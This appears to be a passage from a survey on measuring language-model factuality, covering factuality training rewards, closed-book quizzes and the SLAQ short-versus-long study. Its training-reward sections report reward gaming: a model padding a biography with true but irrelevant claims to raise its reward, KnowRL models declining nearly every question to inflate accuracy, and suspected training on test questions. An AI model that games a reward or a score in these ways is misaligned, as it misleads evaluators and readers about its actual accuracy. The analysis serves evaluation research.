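These choices matter even more when a developer uses the score as a reward in training, because the model will learn whatever raises it. The five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced use different rewards:

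- **FLAME** shows the model pairs of its own answers and teaches it to prefer the one with higher factual precision.
- **FactAlign** labels answers as good or bad by their F1@100, and labels individual sentences as well.
- **KnowRL** rewards correct short answers, and gives smaller rewards for declining to answer.
- **FactGRPO** is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, whose reward combines precision, detail and relevance.
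- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer, tells the model, and rewards it for responding accordingly.

Each method's developers had reported gains, but they had used different models, data and scores. Amatya and colleagues compared all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the results on about 490 biographies. The scores in the last two columns give credit only for claims that are both supported and relevant.

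| Model | Claims per text | Precision | Precision, relevance counted | F1@20, relevance counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

No method clearly beat the untrained model. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.017 higher when relevance counted, a difference that was statistically significant at *K* = 20 but not at *K* = 23. FAITH had the highest precision because it wrote almost nothing. It was trained on short quiz answers, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3.

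A model can earn a high reward from FactGRPO by stating irrelevant facts. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. Nearly all of these claims were true, so the precision part of the reward was 0.93 out of a possible 1. The relevance part was zero, but it could add at most 0.1.

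This example proves that filler can raise the reward, but not that training produced more filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and the share was at least as high for the other methods that produced long biographies. The training run may have been too short for the model to exploit the weakness fully.

KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering scores 3*p* − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' trial runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. A run that followed the published settings, including an initial stage of training on examples, avoided this. But the version that KnowRL's developers released declined 93% of the 500 SimpleQA questions in one test.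 Its correct answers fell from nine to two, yet its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score leaves out declined questions.

Rewards for faithfulness have a similar weakness. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) argues that they favor copying, because a sentence copied from a source is always faithful to it. It cites earlier research on AI search engines, which found that more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

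Developers can reduce the reward from these shortcuts by removing repeated and irrelevant claims before calculating it, and by penalizing the omission of important facts. They also need to test the trained model with a score that was not part of its reward. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model with every method's reward, the rewards gave conflicting results, and FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's texts higher than those of the model trained with FLAME.

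The study leaves open whether training for factuality can work. It used one model with 8 billion parameters, trained each method once, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Training budgets were also smaller than in the original work. FactGRPO was trained for about a tenth of its published number of steps. In a separate reproduction it raised biography precision by one point, compared with the 21 points its developers reported, but after so little training this result is weak evidence about the full method. Some gains held in the original settings, where the released FactAlign model wrote 19% fewer unsupported claims than the model it started from. The audit was small, with 300 claims, and its two raters were among the study's authors.

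### What a report of results should contain

Amatya and colleagues ask future comparisons to use a common test, to take relevance into account, and to publish claim counts and abstention rates. Their results and the other audits suggest reporting the following:

- the prompts, the exact version of the model being tested, and how often it declined to answer
- the number of claims per text, the share supported, refuted and undecided, and the score given to a text with no claims
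- the program that split the text, the model that judged the claims, the source of evidence and the date of the search
- precision with and without irrelevant and repeated claims
- the value of *K*, how the evaluator chose it, and the scores at one or two other values
- the size of the human audit, who the raters were, what evidence they saw and how they settled disagreements
- the table of counts for the two raters, with agreement and kappa
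- the judge's accuracy on accepted and rejected claims, separately for each model in the comparison
- confidence intervals that allow for errors by the judge as well as the choice of prompts
- for a trained model, the reward used in training and its results on a different score

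## Comparing free text with closed-book question answering

Auditing long text takes searches, model calls and hours of human labor. A closed-book quiz needs no searches and little labor, so it could replace the audit if a model's quiz score predicted how accurate its articles are. The most direct evidence comes from one controlled study of small models, in which facts that a model got right in a quiz were often wrong in its longer answers.

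### The quizzes in use

OpenAI made SimpleQA because older question sets such as TriviaQA had become too easy for models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that GPT-4o scored below 40% on the new questions. Google later removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected the answer key to produce SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions. Dates, people and numbers make up 61% of the answers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations with *SimpleQA Verified*.

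FACTS Parametric, the quiz in Google's FACTS suite, has 2,104 questions, half of them private. Google started with questions that many users had shown interest in and chose those on the least common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched the web for each answer, and Google kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer Gemini found. Five open models then tried the questions from memory, and Google dropped every question that any of them answered correctly. Three people checked each remaining question. A typical one is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

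In *The FACTS Leaderboard*'s December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 63.2% and Grok 4 with 58.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers. Google got the same ranking when a panel of three models from different companies did the grading, so the grading probably didn't favor Gemini. The choice of questions might have favored Gemini, because the quiz excluded any question for which Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't find a supported answer.

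AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. A program writes its questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The answer to one is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. These changes alone lower most models' scores, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

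### How the quizzes treat wrong answers

A plain accuracy score treats wrong and declined answers alike. AA-Omniscience separates them. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect, and the model declines *a* questions, then

- index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, not by the total number of answers.

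In its first results, from November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* reports that GPT-5 (high), which is GPT-5 set to high reasoning, got 39% of the questions right, tying for the highest accuracy. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it answered wrongly on 81% of the 61% it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions. Its index was therefore about 39 − 49 = −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but gave fewer wrong answers, and it led with an index of 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

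Scores are now much higher, even on the harder version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If both figures come from the same run, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and partly answered or declined about 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

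Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store much specialist knowledge, so it probably achieves its low rate by declining most questions. A low rate shows that a model seldom makes up an answer, which is useful to know before trusting its articles, but it is weak evidence of how much the model could write.

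Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. The table applies this idea, from AA-Omniscience, to some December 2025 results from FACTS Parametric, whose main score is plain accuracy. Answers that were neither correct nor declined count as wrong, including the few that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 54.2 |
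| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | −25.0 |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 69.1% | −48.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | −0.4 |

OpenAI's o3 has higher accuracy than GPT-5 but scores nine points lower when wrong answers are penalized. GPT-5 mini answers the fewest questions correctly of any model in the table, but with the penalty it scores higher than both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5.

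### Does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers because of an argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to produce likely text. To write only true statements, the model would have to distinguish them from false ones. But an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, follows no pattern that the model could learn, so some false statements will look just as likely as the true one.

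Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But if a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the mark, while "I don't know" always earns nothing. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests will therefore end up with models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a popular chatbot that gave three different wrong dates for co-author Kalai's birthday.

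A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *w* marks and the model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess earns

p − w(1 − p)

on average, which is more than zero only if p > w / (1 + w). With no penalty, every guess pays. With the one-mark penalty in AA-Omniscience, a guess pays only if the model is more likely right than wrong, and with a three-mark penalty only if it is at least 75% sure.

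*Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026. In it, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" evaluations, which tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. An evaluator can then check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. They want existing tests converted to this form because special tests for hallucination rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about. Their code, described in *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, runs four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about declining.

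The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that this argument is not new. Wei and colleagues had already suggested a penalty for wrong answers when they introduced SimpleQA in 2024, though that affects who deserves credit for the argument rather than whether it is right.

Since August 27, 2026, Epoch AI has told models taking SimpleQA Verified that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should give their best guess. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low accuracy score could therefore mean that a model lacked knowledge or that it declined to guess. The instruction cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired its earlier scores.

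Epoch pushes models to answer and measures how many answers they can produce, while Artificial Analysis tells them to answer only if confident and tests whether they can judge what they know. The second test is more relevant to someone who plans to publish a model's articles, because nobody will be there to discount its guesses.

Epoch's figures also weaken the claim that grading explains why models guess. Anthropic and Google faced the same public leaderboards, yet Anthropic trained models that declined most questions, while Google trained one that declined almost none. Grading probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, since developers evidently have some choice over how often their models guess.

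A penalty for errors would also not remove all of them, although Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, presents negative marks as a way to eliminate hallucinations. A penalty can only discourage answers that the model is at least somewhat uncertain about, so it would not stop the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Rewarding a model for declining to answer can also make it decline too often, and in some trial runs of KnowRL the model declined nearly every question.

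Scores for long text, such as F1@K, can also reward guessing, but a model writing a biography can avoid a doubtful fact by writing about something else. A quiz that penalizes guessing therefore tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure, a kind of caution that is rarely visible in an article.

### The same facts asked singly and together

SLAQ, built by ul Islam and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of short and long answers. It holds the facts constant and changes only the length of the request. In one item, five short questions about the Punic Wars cover when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what animals he took into Italy. The long request is to discuss the Punic Wars and cover all five points.

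These 600 topics, with 3,000 facts in total, come from 15 categories of Wikipedia article. Half the articles are among the most viewed in their category and half among the least viewed. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from the articles, and the researchers checked every question by hand, finding errors in about 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the facts in the long answers.

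The 16 open models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. Most got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either form. All but the two smallest were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time.

For nearly every model, the short and long answers to a question agreed 73–78% of the time, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ. Consider a model that gets 52% of facts right singly and 47% right in the longer answers, with 75% agreement:

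| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 37% | 15% |
| Wrong alone | 10% | 38% |

The two results agree more often than the roughly 50% expected by chance, so a quiz answer helps predict whether the longer text will get the same fact right. But of the facts this model gets right in the quiz, it gets only 71% right when it has to write about all five together (37 ÷ 52). These numbers are illustrative, chosen to resemble the results of the best models in the study.

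Ul Islam and colleagues put most weight on a "signed" version of the agreement, which is the share of facts right in both forms minus the share wrong in both. It was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51, and they interpret this as evidence that models fail systematically. But the measure always equals the short accuracy plus the long accuracy minus 1, so it is negative whenever the average of the two is below 50%. The negative values therefore show only that small models got most of these questions wrong, which was already clear from the accuracy figures.

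Ul Islam and colleagues also suggest that 73–78% agreement is an intrinsic property of modern language models, because it barely changed with model size. That can't hold for much stronger models. If a model got 95% of the facts right in both short and long answers, the two would have to agree at least 90% of the time. SLAQ did not test any large current models, so it is still unknown how often they fail to state a fact they know correctly when they write at length. Ul Islam and colleagues mention one similar benchmark, UNCLE, which pairs short and long prompts, but it studies how models express uncertainty and does not compare the two answers fact by fact.

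SLAQ also differs from free writing because its long request lists the five facts the answer should include. In an article about the Punic Wars, the model would choose what to include.

### Position and momentum

In the longer answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues think that handling several requests at once makes recall harder. The decline could also have two other causes. The grader marked a fact wrong if the answer didn't mention it, so models that skipped the last point would lose marks without stating anything false. The later questions may also have been harder, if o3-mini started with the basic facts and moved on to finer details.

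The study does not report shuffling the questions or comparing their difficulty by position. The comparison would need no new answers, since the models had already answered all 3,000 questions one at a time. If the questions asked fifth were also about 20 points harder when asked alone, their position would explain none of the difference.

The researchers also found what they call momentum. The next fact was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, 45% after a right answer, 30% after a wrong answer, and 24% after three wrong ones. They conclude that right answers reinforce one another and that errors cascade.

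Runs like these appear even if no answer influences the next. Suppose half the topics are easy, with a 60% chance of getting each fact right, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Within a topic, every answer is independent. A model that has just given four right answers is almost certainly on an easy topic, so its chance of getting the next one right is close to 60%:

(0.6⁵ + 0.2⁵) / (0.6⁴ + 0.2⁴) = 0.595.

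The same method gives the other figures.

| What came just before | Right next time, SLAQ | Right next time, independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| Four right answers | 57% | 60% |
| A right answer | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong answers, from the start | 24% | 24% |

This toy model comes close to all four figures without including momentum. Its assumption is realistic, because SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure articles. The match doesn't prove that momentum is absent, and there is separate evidence that models sometimes build on their own mistakes, but the SLAQ figures are not evidence of momentum. One could test for momentum by taking only facts that the model gets right when asked alone, and checking whether it gets them wrong more often after an error in the longer answer.

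Ul Islam and colleagues also studied which components four small Qwen models relied on for each answer. They identified these by switching off one component at a time and recording how much this weakened the correct answer. The components used for the two answers overlapped modestly more when a model got a fact right in both forms (0.32) than when it got the fact right in only one (0.27). A simple classifier using six such measures distinguished the two groups of facts with about 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may therefore be able to retrieve a fact through one set of components but not another, though the comparison doesn't show whether the difference in components causes the failure or merely accompanies it.

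### Answers that a model holds but seldom gives

If a model can get a fact wrong in one form and right in another, then either test alone will underestimate what it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the shortfall in *Inside-Out*. They used open models and collected many right and wrong answers to each question. For a given question, they defined the model's knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

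They calculated this with two kinds of score. An external score uses what is observable from outside the model, such as the probability that it would write the answer. An internal score comes from a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the answer. On average, the internal score revealed 40% more knowledge than the external one, in relative terms. In some cases the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

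This is good evidence that failing a quiz question doesn't prove the model lacks the information. It is less clear how useful the hidden knowledge would be. The classifier judges answers that somebody has supplied, and recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one, for models as for people. Hidden knowledge doesn't help the reader of an encyclopedia unless the model writes it down.

Simple changes to a prompt can bring out more of what a model knows. GenRead, for example, has the model write a background document first. Epoch's instruction to guess addresses a different obstacle, a model's tendency not to commit to an answer. A quiz score therefore measures what a model states under one set of instructions, and an article written under other instructions may contain more or less of what it knows.

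### Do quiz rankings match rankings on long text?

An evaluator choosing among models needs to know whether the one with the best quiz score will also write the most accurate articles. No published study seems to have tested this directly by ranking a few dozen models on both a quiz and text written from memory, then correlating the two rankings.

Existing results give only limited evidence on whether models that do well on closed-book quizzes also write more accurate free text. Gemini 3 Pro scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 4.5 on FACTS Parametric, but their average error rates in HalluHard without web search were almost the same. This suggests that a large lead on a quiz need not carry over to free text, although HalluHard also penalizes wrong citations and includes coding, so it isn't a clean test of factual knowledge. GAMUT suggests that a lead may carry over, since Gemini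 models took the top three places on its text-only version too. The comparison of LLMpedia with MMLU doesn't help answer the question, because it compares one model's percentages on two different scales.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs the same models on SimpleQA, FActScore's biographies and LongFact, but it tests only two, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Its scoring could also make the short-form and long-form rankings differ for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A long answer counts as correct only if every claim in it is correct, and a refusal also counts as correct because it contains no claims. A short quiz answer has to match the reference. Frequent refusals would therefore raise a model's long-form ranking and lower its short-form ranking.

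A correlation between quiz and article scores across only a few models would also be too imprecise to show much. For example, *MAD-Fact* (2025), which ranks models on long answers, reports a correlation of 0.70 between its score and human ratings, with a p-value of 0.036. These figures imply about nine data points, presumably one for each model. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.07 and 0.93.

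The choice of models matters as much as their number. *MAD-Fact* finds that larger and newer models are generally more accurate in long answers, and the same is broadly true of quizzes. A study that mixed old, small models with new, large ones would therefore almost certainly find a high correlation between quiz scores and long-answer accuracy. A more useful study would test whether a quiz can separate closely matched models, since large differences are obvious without one. It would need many models of similar strength, the same subjects in both tests and the same instructions about declining to answer.

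### What a quiz does better

Quiz questions come with checked answers. In FACTS Parametric, three people confirmed each reference answer, so when GPT-5 gets a question wrong, its error is rarely in doubt. Free text has no such reference, so many claims can end up undecided, as they did in LLMpedia.

Grading a quiz also takes little work and gives nearly the same result each time. The grader makes one short comparison per answer and doesn't have to extract claims or search web pages. When Artificial Analysis repeated the original AA-Omniscience ten times with a sample of models, the standard deviation of the index was below 0.005, which presumably means half a point on the scale from −100 to 100. VeriScore, by contrast, often extracts a different list of claims when an evaluator runs it again. With 3,000 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 79% is about 1.5 points, so a quiz of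 that size can detect small improvements between versions of a model.

These advantages last only while the questions stay hard and unfamiliar. Epoch suspects that one Alibaba model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on the questions in SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis guards against this by publishing some questions and keeping others private. When it launched version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the two groups had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones.

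Evaluators can also use a quiz to find out why a model omitted a fact. If its paragraph about Michio Sugeno never mentions the Frank Rosenblatt Award, the evaluator can ask the model who received the award in 2010. If it answers correctly, it had the fact and left it out, so better instructions might fix the paragraph. Otherwise, it is more likely to need a source to work from.
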